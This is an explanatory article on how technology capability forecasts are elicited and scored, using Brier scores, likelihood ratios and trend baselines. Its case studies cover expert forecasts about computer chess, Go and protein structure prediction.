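# How well experts have forecast when technologies would reach specific capability thresholds

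## How a forecast of a capability threshold is made and scored

Technology forecasting means estimating what machines and methods will be able to do, and when. Governments, companies and research funders commission these forecasts, and many of their questions are about when a technology will reach a capability threshold. They might ask when a computer will first beat the best Go player, when a car will first carry passengers without a human driver, or when a quantum computer will first break RSA, a widely used form of encryption. Experts have made such forecasts since at least the 1960s, and enough time has passed to check many of them.

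Some forecasts are only remarks, such as a newspaper's report that a scientist called a machine impossible, or ten years off, when nobody had asked the scientist for a probability. An elicited forecast is a dated or probabilistic answer to a set question, often one that many people answered at once. Most of the methods below need elicited forecasts, because a remark seldom contains enough information to score.

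Forecasters of a capability threshold are predicting a threshold event, a definite, datable first achievement by a technology that on any given day has either happened or not. Because the outcome is only yes or no, the forecast is scored on the probability the forecaster gave beforehand. A price forecast can instead be scored on how far it missed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of a tournament the institute ran in 2022, reports that specialists in the field gave a median forecast of $3.50 a kilogram for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The actual cost was $7.50, so their forecast was $4 too low, while a forecast of $7 would have been nearly right. Anyone can turn a price into a threshold event by naming a level and a date, such as "below $4 by 2030", but then a price of $4.05 counts as a no.

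### From a belief to a curve

Few experts have a single date in mind. Suppose a survey asks a roboticist when a robot will first fold laundry as well as a person can, and the roboticist gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. These are three points on a curve that rises with time and gives the probability that the event has happened by any given year. The roboticist therefore puts 10% on the first five years, 40% on the next five, 40% on the decade after that, and 10% on later than 20 years or never.

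Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, used this method on 352 machine-learning researchers. They fitted a gamma distribution, a standard type of smooth curve, to each person's three points by minimizing the squared errors. For the roboticist, a gamma curve with shape 4 and scale 2.8 years comes close, giving about 11%, 48% and 93% at the three dates. The curve also gives probabilities for years nobody asked about, such as 32% at year 8 and 78% at year 15, which depend more on the statistician's choice of curve than on the roboticist's judgment. Because a gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, it can't represent a belief that the event may never happen.

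Grace and colleagues averaged the curves year by year to get a group forecast. If the roboticist gives a 50% chance by year 10 and another forecaster gives 10%, the group forecast for that year is 30%.

A survey can collect the points in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents are given percentages and supply the years, as in the laundry example, while in the fixed-years format they are given years and supply the percentages. The two formats are logically equivalent, but people answer them differently.

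### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, published an early check of calibration in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), which sorted 85 rain forecasts by stated probability. It rained half the time when the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more. The forecaster could tell wet days from dry ones, but the high probabilities were too high.

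Calibration alone is a weak test. A person who says 50% before every toss of a fair coin has perfect calibration and no insight, a point Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, makes about forecasters who stick to easy questions. Brier wanted a single number that would also improve when a forecaster moved towards 0% or 100% and was right to do so. The usual modern form is

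$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. (Brier's own formula added the squared miss for "rain" to the one for "no rain", so scores in the 1950 paper are twice as large as modern ones.)

Say the roboticist also forecast five household tasks for a date that has now passed:

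| Task | Probability given | Happened? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a shirt | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Load a dishwasher | 0.7 | Yes | 0.09 |
| Make a bed | 0.5 | No | 0.25 |
| Iron a shirt | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |
| Change a duvet cover | 0.1 | No | 0.01 |

The squared differences add up to 0.40, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.08, which is very good. With so few questions, though, one surprise can outweigh all the other results. If a laboratory had mastered the duvet cover just before the deadline, the squared difference in that row would have been 0.81, and the score would have tripled to 0.24.

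Squaring the error encourages forecasters to report the probability they believe. If the roboticist believes there is a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, which is better than the 0.30 from reporting 100% or the 0.25 from reporting 50%. No other number gives a better expected score, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Brier wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

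A raw score means little without a baseline. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25, whatever happens. Picking each probability at random between 0% and 100% gives about 0.33 on average. Levermore (2023) uses both figures as baselines in scoring a survey of AI researchers. Choosing between 0% and 100% by coin flip gives 0.5 on average.

The 0.25 mark is less demanding than it looks because it doesn't account for how common the events were. In Brier's worked example, it rained on 3 days out of 10. Someone who knew only that and forecast 30% every day would have scored 0.21 in the modern form. If just 1 event in 10 happens, saying 10% every time scores 0.09. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable, and a forecaster of rare events can score well by giving a low probability every time. A fair objection to the 30% yardstick is that nobody knows the right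 percentage in advance. Weather forecasters can estimate it from decades of records, but someone forecasting the first machine of its kind has much less evidence to use.

### One event, and events that have not happened yet

In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and four years later he was overseeing a working reactor. When someone asked him at the time what "remote" meant, he said ten percent. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, points out that events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this famous miss may have been one of those times. We would need a longer list of Fermi's forecasts to tell whether his probabilities were accurate.

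The list would have to be quite long to test calibration. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events, there is a 35% chance that none of them happens and a 7% chance that three or more do. Even three hits in ten would therefore not be strong evidence of bad calibration. Technological events are also rarely unrelated. One advance in robot hands could bring about the shirt, dishwasher and bed milestones in the same year, and those three rows would then count as closer to one independent forecast than three.

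*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasts about AI that matches people in all areas, acknowledges that nobody can be calibrated directly on the arrival of such AI. The review recommends tracking accuracy on smaller questions that resolve sooner, but acknowledges that applying the results to long-range forecasts is an open problem.

Two forecasters can be compared on a single outcome using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave. In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers with different views of how AI would advance, disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records Christiano at 8% and Yudkowsky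 at 16%. If an AI won gold, the ratio would favour Yudkowsky by 16 to 8, or 2 to 1, which Christiano called one "bit" of credit (a bit is a factor of two). If none did, the ratio would favour Christiano by 92 to 84, about 1.1 to 1 or an eighth of a bit, which is weak evidence because both men expected that outcome.

The Olympiad question resolved yes in July 2025. Christiano had first written that, given a yes, an observer who had weighted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. He moved the sentence to a footnote after a commenter objected. Each man had spent a few hours at most on the question, so the bet mostly tested forecasts made quickly. The 2-to-1 ratio follows correctly from their two probabilities, but it justifies a much smaller change in how much to trust their broader worldviews.

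The same arithmetic applies while the event has yet to happen. Suppose ten years pass and no robot folds laundry. The roboticist gave even odds of that, so it hardly refutes the forecast. But suppose a more sceptical colleague had given a robot a 10% chance of folding laundry by year 10 and a 30% chance by year 20. The colleague gave a 90% chance that no robot would do so in the first decade, against the roboticist's 50%, a ratio of 1.8 to 1 in the colleague's favour. If no robot has folded laundry by year 20, the colleague had given that outcome a 70% chance and the roboticist 10%, so the ratio is 7 to 1. A robot may still fold laundry soon afterwards, but by then there is considerable evidence against the roboticist's curve.

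Statisticians meet this problem in survival analysis, where a study may end before the event occurs. They call such data right-censored. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) proposes applying the same cut-off to the forecast as to the observations, then scoring the result. With a cut-off at year 10, the roboticist's forecast keeps its detail for the first decade, and all the later probability is combined into a single 50% chance that the event has not happened yet. The paper derives a version of the Brier score on this principle. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) covers the case where observation stops on the same date for every event, as it does for anyone who checks old technology forecasts today.

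Leaving out pending events biases the score. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 events a 50% chance of happening within 20 years, and 25 have happened by year 10. The other 75 questions stay open until the event happens or year 20 passes. An analyst who scores only the settled questions therefore finds 25 events, all of which happened, and concludes that the forecasters were far too cautious, when they may have been exactly right. To avoid this bias, the analyst can either treat pending events as censored data or score only questions whose deadlines have passed.

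### How the record misleads

All of this assumes a fair sample of forecasts, which the best-known ones are not. Muehlhauser observes that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on anecdotes, with writers listing successful predictions to show that it works or failed ones to show that it doesn't. One often-cited failure is Wilbur Wright's supposed forecast in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The philosopher Toby Ord repeats it in *The Precipice* and notes in a footnote that it comes from a speech Wright made in 1908, when he had already flown and the failed prediction made a good story. Aird remarks that Wright may have made a real forecast, expressed a moment of frustration, or misremembered what he had said.

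Early AI forecasts have the same problem. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources and found some real over-optimism, but also some questionable quotations. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine of average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would within twenty years be capable of "any work that a man can do", but the same passage went on to list the jobs in which people would keep their advantage, a part that is rarely quoted. Forecasts elicited in a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists look much more cautious than the *Life* quotation, with 27% expecting human-level machines within 20 years and 42% expecting them to take more than 50.

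The four expert blunders are weak evidence that experts forecast badly, because people found them by looking for blunders. Aird reckons they would have found four almost as easily if experts were right 99% of the time as if experts were right 1% of the time, so the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is close to 1. Aird's critics had a reasonable reply about Fermi, though. An expert who says "remote" and means 10% has misled the audience even if the 10% was sound, and Fermi did think failure much more likely than success.

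People may also be tempted to decide what a forecast meant after the fact. Muehlhauser gives the example of a 1964 prediction that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Forecasters guard against this problem with resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. Where no rule seems possible, they can name a judge. For example, one question in the 2022 tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists.

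Written criteria can exclude the capability the forecaster had in mind. The Olympiad challenge behind the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet required the AI's code to be public before the contest. Yudkowsky saw that this could produce a "no" even if the capability existed, and restated his forecast to cover the capability alone. Because he did so in 2021, years before the outcome was known, the change was a clarification and not the excuse it would have been in 2025.

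The most common confusion is over whether a forecast is about a technology being feasible, being achieved or being widely used, which may happen decades apart. The surveys of AI researchers ask about feasibility. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. For broader questions about machines replacing human workers, the survey added the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", but Grace and colleagues still suspect that some respondents had adoption in mind.

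People planning ahead often want to know whether a task will be feasible, but feasibility is hard to check. A public demonstration proves that a task was feasible, but a task can be feasible without one, because laboratories may have had other priorities or may have succeeded without announcing it. Levermore counted only publicly disclosed achievements, which probably makes the count too low. Even with this rule, deciding which tasks had been achieved took judgement, and the estimate was 10 of 32 by early 2023, with a 90% range from 7 to 15. When the outcomes are this uncertain, a difference of a few hundredths between two Brier scores means little.

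### What an expert ought to beat

An expert's forecast is worth having only if it is better than one a person with no expertise could have made. The simplest such forecast is "no change", which assumes that tomorrow will look like today. For a threshold event that means giving 0% every time, so the Brier score equals the share of events that happened. In the table of household tasks it would have been 0.40, five times worse than the roboticist's. "No change" is hard to beat on rare events. If 1 event in 20 happens, it scores 0.05, and so does an expert who gave each event 10%, even though the expert's forecast would have been more useful to anyone who had to prepare for the one that happened.

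The other standard baseline is trend extrapolation, which extends a measured series with no expert judgement about the outcome. If the best robot folds 60% of garments correctly this year and the figure has been rising by six points a year, a straight line reaches 90% in five years. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters, including experts, did not beat either baseline on the questions that have resolved so far. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

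However, many threshold events have no data series to extrapolate. Christiano noted that there was almost no trend to extrapolate for the Olympiad. In such cases, a checker can instead compare the expert with a random guesser, who has a one-in-two chance of being right on a yes-or-no question. Beating a random guesser is much easier than beating an extrapolation, so it is weaker evidence of the expert's skill.

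## Computers that beat the best players at chess and Go

Forecasters can extrapolate progress in chess and Go because programs can earn ratings, as human players do. A chess rating rises and falls with a player's results, and the gap between two ratings gives each player's expected share of the points in a match. A player rated 200 points higher should take about three-quarters of the points, and one rated 400 higher about nine-tenths. Chess programs have played rated games since the late 1960s, so anyone forecasting when one would defeat the world champion could see how far behind programs were and how fast they were catching up.

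### Chess forecasts from 1957 to 1997

The best-known forecast is older than those ratings. On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America, written with Allen Newell, a fellow AI pioneer. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". It also predicted that by 1967 a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or qualitative statements. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints the passage.

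The chess prediction took almost forty years to come true. Simon and Newell had little to go on when they made it. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that no program could even follow the rules of chess until 1958. Simon never took the forecast back. When the computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to ask for its source, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). That is hard to accept for the chess prediction, which missed its deadline by thirty years. But people quote it because it failed, and later forecasts were much closer.

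By 1982 the strongest programs were playing at master level. At that year's North American Computer Chess Championship, the computer scientist Monroe Newborn said a program could be world champion within five years, and Ken Thompson, who had helped build the chess machine Belle, said it would take more than twenty. Others said never, and the most common guess was around 2000. Two years later a panel of experts disagreed about whether it would ever happen, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

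In 1968 David Levy, an International Master who wrote about computer chess, bet that no program would beat him within ten years, and he won. During that decade he wrote that an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book", but in a 1979 interview, excerpted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he said he was certain that one would come. In 1986 he plotted programs' performance ratings from 1967 to 1985 and extended the line, which reached world-champion level in 1994.

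Three years later, at the World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players named the year when they expected a program to be "able to defeat the human World Champion". *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, an online discussion (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), gives the results from a book by Levy and Newborn. The mean answer was 2005, and the median was about 2000. Levy himself answered 2014, although his line had given 1994. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, three years after the line's date and seventeen years before Levy's own.

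### What happens to a mean without the "never" answers

The Edmonton mean leaves out everyone who said "never", because "never" cannot be averaged with a year. It is therefore earlier than the group as a whole expected.

Leaving answers of "never" out of an average can change it considerably, as five of the forecasts show. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips for Deep Blue and its predecessor Deep Thought, said 1994. Larry Kaufman said 1995, Robert Hyatt 2000, Levy 2014 and David Cahlander never. Without Cahlander, the average is just under 2001. If he had given the less extreme answer of 2100, the average of all five would have been about 2021.

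The median works better because "never" counts as later than every date, so the middle of the five answers is 2000 whether Cahlander says 2100 or never. A median can also show when most of a group thinks the event will never happen, because the middle answer is then "never".

Leaving the sceptics out of the Edmonton mean made the experts' forecast look more accurate than it was. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, so the mean of 2005 was already too late, and including the sceptics would have made it later still. If a technology turned out to be impossible, the same omission would leave out the forecasters who were right.

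### Forecasts from the people building the machines

Hsu and colleagues, who built Deep Thought, based their forecast on hardware speed. A chess program looks ahead by trying moves and replies, and each extra half-move, or ply, multiplies the positions it must examine by about six. Experience suggested that each extra ply added about 200 rating points. The team planned a machine at least 1,000 times faster, which could search just under four plies deeper and so gain nearly 800 points. Deep Thought was playing at about 2600, so the predicted rating for its successor was about 3400, 500 points above Kasparov's record rating. They thought it might beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992".

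The hardware took longer than planned, and the rule for converting speed into strength probably overestimated the gain from faster search. In 1997 Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, a fifth of the number the team had planned but still about 270 times Deep Thought's speed. By that rule, it should have played at a rating of about 3200 and scored about five points out of six against Kasparov. It won by 3½ to 2½, after losing 4–2 a year earlier at half the speed. Although the two matches totaled only twelve games, Deep Blue fell far short of the predicted results.

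By contrast, Hyatt, who wrote the champion program Cray Blitz, moved his forecast from 2000 to 2010–2020 in the 1993 discussion that Phelps and Whitley had begun. He based much of his reasoning on the persistent difficulty of evaluating an isolated passed pawn, which has no friendly pawns beside it and no enemy pawns in its path. Such a pawn wins some games and loses others, and his program could not distinguish the two cases.

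Hyatt had reason to see chess knowledge as the obstacle. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and Toshinori Munakata attribute most of Deep Blue's improvement between the two matches to better chess knowledge, since doubling its speed added only a fraction of a ply to its search. But Hyatt overestimated how long other people would need to supply that knowledge. After studying the difficulty for four years, he had moved his forecast from three years too late to at least thirteen years too late.

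Top players tended to underrate computers. In January 1988 a reporter asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. He said "No way," but Deep Thought beat one ten months later. In 1989 he called the idea of a computer world champion "Ridiculous!", according to Chess History's *Chess and Computers*. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan expected Kasparov to win the 1997 match easily. These were remarks rather than elicited forecasts, and Kasparov had a stake in the answer.

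### Who was nearly right about chess

After the match, Levy (1997), in *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess*, went back over two decades of predictions to see who had been almost right, and by how much. He compared the guesses with two extrapolations, one based on positions examined per second and the other on the yearly gain in playing strength. The forecasts above can be compared with the 1997 result in the same way:

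| Forecast | Made in | Answer | Against May 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | By 1967 | 30 years early |
| Newborn | 1982 | By 1987 | 10 years early |
| Most common guess at the 1982 championship | 1982 | About 2000 | 3 years late |
| Thompson | 1982 | After 2002 | At least 5 years late |
| Levy's line through program ratings | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Edmonton median | 1989 | About 2000 | 3 years late |
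| Edmonton mean, without "never" | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Levy's own answer | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | Perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
| Hyatt, revised | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

None of these forecasters gave a probability, so Brier scores can't be calculated. The trend line and the group's middle forecast were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than most individual forecasters. Both did respectably for forecasts made eight to fifteen years ahead.

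The accuracy of these forecasts depends on what "defeat" means. One person in the 1993 discussion answered 1996 for a single game and 2020 for a match. Kasparov first lost a game to Deep Blue in February 1996 and lost a match to it in May 1997. Hyatt said the question implied a match. Jay Whitley, who had posted the Edmonton results, took it to mean a computer demonstrably superior to the champion, which is a stricter test. Levy did not think Deep Blue had passed that test, and placed it among the world's top four with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. Vladimir Kramnik drew a match with a leading program in 2002, Kasparov drew two in 2003, and Kramnik lost one 4–2 in 2006. If clear superiority came around 2005 or 2006, the Edmonton mean was almost exactly right and Levy's line was more than ten years early. But the question asked only when a program would be "able to defeat"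 the champion, and that happened in 1997.

### Go forecasts from 1997 to 2014

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. The game has far too many possible positions for the kind of search that worked in chess, and programs were still weak in 1997. That July, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen amateur player, told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years, or even longer, for a computer to beat humans at Go. It took nineteen years. Hut was not an expert on AI, so his remark is poor evidence of what AI researchers believed.

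Hsu made a much better forecast in October 2007, when he wrote in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that a world-champion-level Go machine could be built within ten years, using the same brute-force approach as Deep Blue. He was right about the date. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of modern times, 4–1 in March 2016, and Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in May 2017.

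Hsu's forecast was correct, but he was wrong about the method, so its success is not evidence for his reasoning. AlphaGo searched ahead, but it used two neural networks to make the search manageable. One picked out promising moves and the other estimated who was winning. Both were trained on human games and on AlphaGo's games against itself.

In June 2012, at a celebration of Alan Turing's centenary, the moderator of a panel asked for a show of hands on when computers would win at Go. The moderator began with many decades and went down in steps to ten years. One person, who turned out to be right, spoke up for less than ten years, to laughter. People sometimes describe this vote as a poll of 33 winners of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. That many winners were due to attend the event, but the moderator asked the whole audience.

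The show of hands was a bad way to elicit forecasts. Some of the audience apparently took "fifty years" to mean "about fifty years from now" and others took it to mean "within fifty years". Under the second interpretation, everyone who raised a hand was right. Many people did not raise a hand. Thompson had also just warned the audience that people at a computer-chess championship around 1980 had been far too optimistic, although his own forecast for chess had been at least five years too late. Still, few people raised a hand for "less than ten", which suggests that few were ready to defend an early date in public.

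The most quoted forecast came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs. When Wired magazine asked him in May 2014 how long a program would take to beat a top human, he guessed ten years. Wired warned that this "may prove too optimistic" (Oremus 2016, *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?*). AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 22 months later.

### What the trend in Go predicted

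A weaker Go player can start with extra stones on the board, and amateur ranks are roughly one such stone apart. Programs had improved by about one stone a year for decades. In June 2012 the program Zen held a rank of 5 dan, a strong amateur level, on a popular Go server, and the best humans were within about five stones of it. That March Zen had beaten a top professional with a four-stone handicap, which fits the estimate. A straight line then gives

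$$2012.5 + \frac{5\ \text{stones}}{1\ \text{stone per year}} = 2017.5$$

or the middle of 2017. The size of the gap is uncertain by a stone or two, so the plausible range runs from about mid-2015 to mid-2019. AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol was some fifteen months ahead of the central date, which puts it a little more than one stone above the line and well within the error. The match against Ke Jie was within weeks of the central date. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, treats 2017 as a reasonable date for a program overtaking the best human, partly because a new version that October won 89 games out of 100 against the one that had beaten Ke Jie.

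People made this calculation with hindsight, after AlphaGo had won. A fairer test is a forecast by the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita, who extended the trend in 2011 and expected programs to overtake humans in 2015, which was at most a year or two early. But progress slowed for a while after 2012, so anyone who extended the trend again in early 2015 would have predicted a later date.

AlphaGo also had a larger team and much more hardware than the programs that made up the trend. Its team had 15 to 20 people, and its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. Extra hardware alone could take the program from amateur to professional strength. Zen, which was mostly one person's work, seems to have taken until about 2018 to reach AlphaGo's level. DeepMind probably brought forward the date when a program beat the best players by about two years, so forecasters who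 extended the old trend also needed to guess that a rich company would take up the game.

### Were experts wrong by a decade?

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that AlphaGo reached its milestone "a decade before many experts thought possible". Versions of this claim have circulated since AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* quotes Toby Manning of the British Go Association, who refereed that match, as saying people had felt it would take "another 10 years or so".

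Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, objected in early 2016 that nobody had rigorously collected expert opinion on Go and that the experts who had commented were divided. When he asked Michael Bowling, a leading researcher on poker programs, about superhuman Go in early 2015, Bowling said it would take five years at most. At a meeting of game-AI specialists about a year before the Fan Hui result became public, people generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. Brundage and others had also said publicly that Coulom was too pessimistic.

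The objection is right about the evidence, because no survey before AlphaGo asked a defined group of experts for dates. The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers asked about Go, but only about a program limited to as much practice as a human gets. Without such a survey, nobody can say how far off the typical expert was. Coulom's guess pointed to 2024, which was eight years late, while Hsu and Bowling were both right.

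But Brundage's own examples are just as informal. They include a conversation and the mood of a meeting, and he selected them after the event. They show that experts disagreed, but not that most expected a win soon. Hassabis's "many experts" may well be literally true. No survey supports the stronger claim that experts as a group were wrong by a decade, and the trend did not point to such a late date either.

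Forecasts for the match against Lee Sedol were easier to check, because they concerned a fixed event only weeks away. Scientific American collected several in January 2016, after AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui had become public. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance, for a Brier score of 0.25. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had solved draughts, would have bet on Lee Sedol, though he thought AlphaGo might succeed within a year or two. He pointed out that chess machines had been regularly beating grandmasters for eight years before Deep Blue beat the champion. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol five months after its first win over a professional.

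## Predicting protein structures from sequence

After AlphaGo, DeepMind turned to predicting the shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had been working on for half a century. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and its function in the cell depends on that shape. Finding the shape in a laboratory takes expensive equipment and sometimes years of work. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen won a Nobel Prize in 1972 for showing that the sequence of amino acids should be enough to determine the shape, so in principle a computer could predict it from the sequence alone.

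Anyone forecasting when computers would be able to predict protein structures from sequence had unusually good data, because a competition called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has measured progress every two years since 1994, using a numerical score and independent judges.

### How CASP scores a prediction

CASP's organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just determined, or soon will, but have not made public. They send the sequences to research groups, which usually have three weeks to submit predicted structures. The groups therefore cannot look up the answers or adjust their programs to fit them. In the 2020 round, 97 groups submitted more than 67,000 predictions, according to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021).

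The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and measure how far each residue (each amino acid in the chain) is from its true position. They find the percentage of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, an ångström being a ten-billionth of a metre, and average the four percentages:

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

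If a prediction for a protein of 100 residues places 40 within 1 ångström of the right position, 70 within 2, 90 within 4 and all 100 within 8, its score is (40 + 70 + 90 + 100) / 4 = 75. A score of 90 requires much greater accuracy, for example 70 residues within 1 ångström, 92 within 2, 98 within 4 and all 100 within 8.

Random predictions score about 20. At 50 the overall fold is usually right, and above 90 most of the small details are too. The organisers treated 90 as comparable to experiment. CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), the press release for that year's results, explains that above 90 the remaining differences are about as large as expected from laboratory errors. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who builds structure-prediction programs and competed in 2018, instead puts experimental accuracy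 at 95 in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020).

### Scores from 1994 to 2020

The scores for a whole round include many proteins that resemble ones with known structures, which a program can use as templates. The hardest proteins have no such templates, so their scores are lower and better measure whether a program can predict a new shape.

| Round | Best median, all proteins | Best score, hardest proteins |
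|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 47 | |
| 2002 | About 60 | |
| 2016 | | About 40 |
| 2018 (AlphaFold) | | About 58 |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 92.4 | About 85 |

The two early medians come from Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*, which reports that scores then stagnated. The 2016 and 2018 figures are averages for a single team, taken from a 2018 blog post by automatic-ally, *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*. The figure of 85 is the value for the hardest targets on a trend line that Kryshtafovych and colleagues fitted to the best models from any team, nearly all of which were AlphaFold 2's. The comparison with earlier years is therefore approximate.

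Progress on the hardest proteins resumed after 2012 because researchers compared the sequences of related proteins for clues about which residues touch. When two residues touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other. AlphaFold used a neural network to estimate distances between residues from these clues, then searched for a shape that fitted those distances. For AlphaFold 2, DeepMind redesigned the system and trained it as a whole, from the related sequences to the final coordinates.

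AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the proteins in the 2020 round. AlQuraishi had worried that some predictions might be very bad despite a high median, but only five of the program's 93 predictions scored below 70. Three of the five were for parts of larger complexes, and the shapes of these parts depend on neighbours the program had no information about. Laboratories had determined the other two structures by a method often used on floppy proteins, which may have no single shape to predict.

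### What a trend line would have shown

In December 2018, in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi estimated that AlphaFold had improved on the previous round by about 1.8 times the recent average. It had gained about 18 points, so the usual gain was about ten. Someone who extended that line from 2016 would have expected a score of 60 on the hardest proteins in 2020. The line reaches AlphaFold 2's actual score of 85 in

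$$2016 + 2\ \text{years} \times \frac{85 - 40}{10} = 2025$$

which means that CASP would first have recorded it in the 2026 round, six years after it did.

Even this estimate depends on ignoring most of the history. The curve had been almost flat for about ten years before 2012. Including those years would have made the average gain about 20 points in 14 years, and the line would not have reached 85 until the late 2040s. The choice of starting year mattered less for chess and Go because programs had improved fairly steadily for decades. For proteins, it moved the forecast by more than twenty years, and the forecaster could not have told from the 2016 data which starting year was better.

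AlQuraishi took AlphaFold's 2018 result into account and wrote that if the trend continued, "perhaps in two CASPs" the average score would be around 85 and people could consider prediction of the overall fold solved. A similar forecast comes from averaging two ordinary gains of ten points each with AlphaFold's gain of 18, which gives nearly 13 points a round and a score of about 83 in 2022. AlphaFold 2 reached that level in 2020, two years early. Extrapolating from AlphaFold's gain alone, the steepest reasonable projection, gives 76 for 2020, still nine points too low.

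AlQuraishi himself saw "no real reason" to expect the trend to continue without new ideas, and suspected that people were too optimistic, since DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time boost. His expectations held up well for the other teams. He had expected a typical error of about 4 ångströms by 2022, and thought the runner-up's results in 2020 were consistent with that. AlphaFold 2's typical error was 1.6 ångströms. As in Go, the trend described the progress the field would make without an exceptional effort by DeepMind.

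### The missing forecasts

No elicited forecast of progress in protein structure prediction from before November 2020 seems to be on record in a form that could be scored. The subject would have been easy to survey because it had a public score and a fixed timetable.

Japan's national Delphi surveys, which ask thousands of experts when various advances will arrive, are the most likely place to find a forecast for predicting protein structure from sequence. *第７回技術予測調査（抜粋）* (2001), from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), lists the life-science topics that the experts thought most important. They expected a method for inferring a new protein's function from DNA sequences by 2009, and one for predicting a protein's activity from its structure by 2012. Predicting the structure itself is not on the list. It may be among the less prominent topics, since these surveys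 are very long. NISTEP's *The Fifth Technology Forecast Survey* (1992) had 1,149 topics and looked ahead to 2020. Its respondents expected many of the life-science advances to come later than those in most other fields.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus give a 99% chance of a breakthrough in accurately predicting protein structure before 2031, which is unsurprising after AlphaFold 2's result in 2020. Any forecasts made before that result would be the most useful evidence of what people expected.

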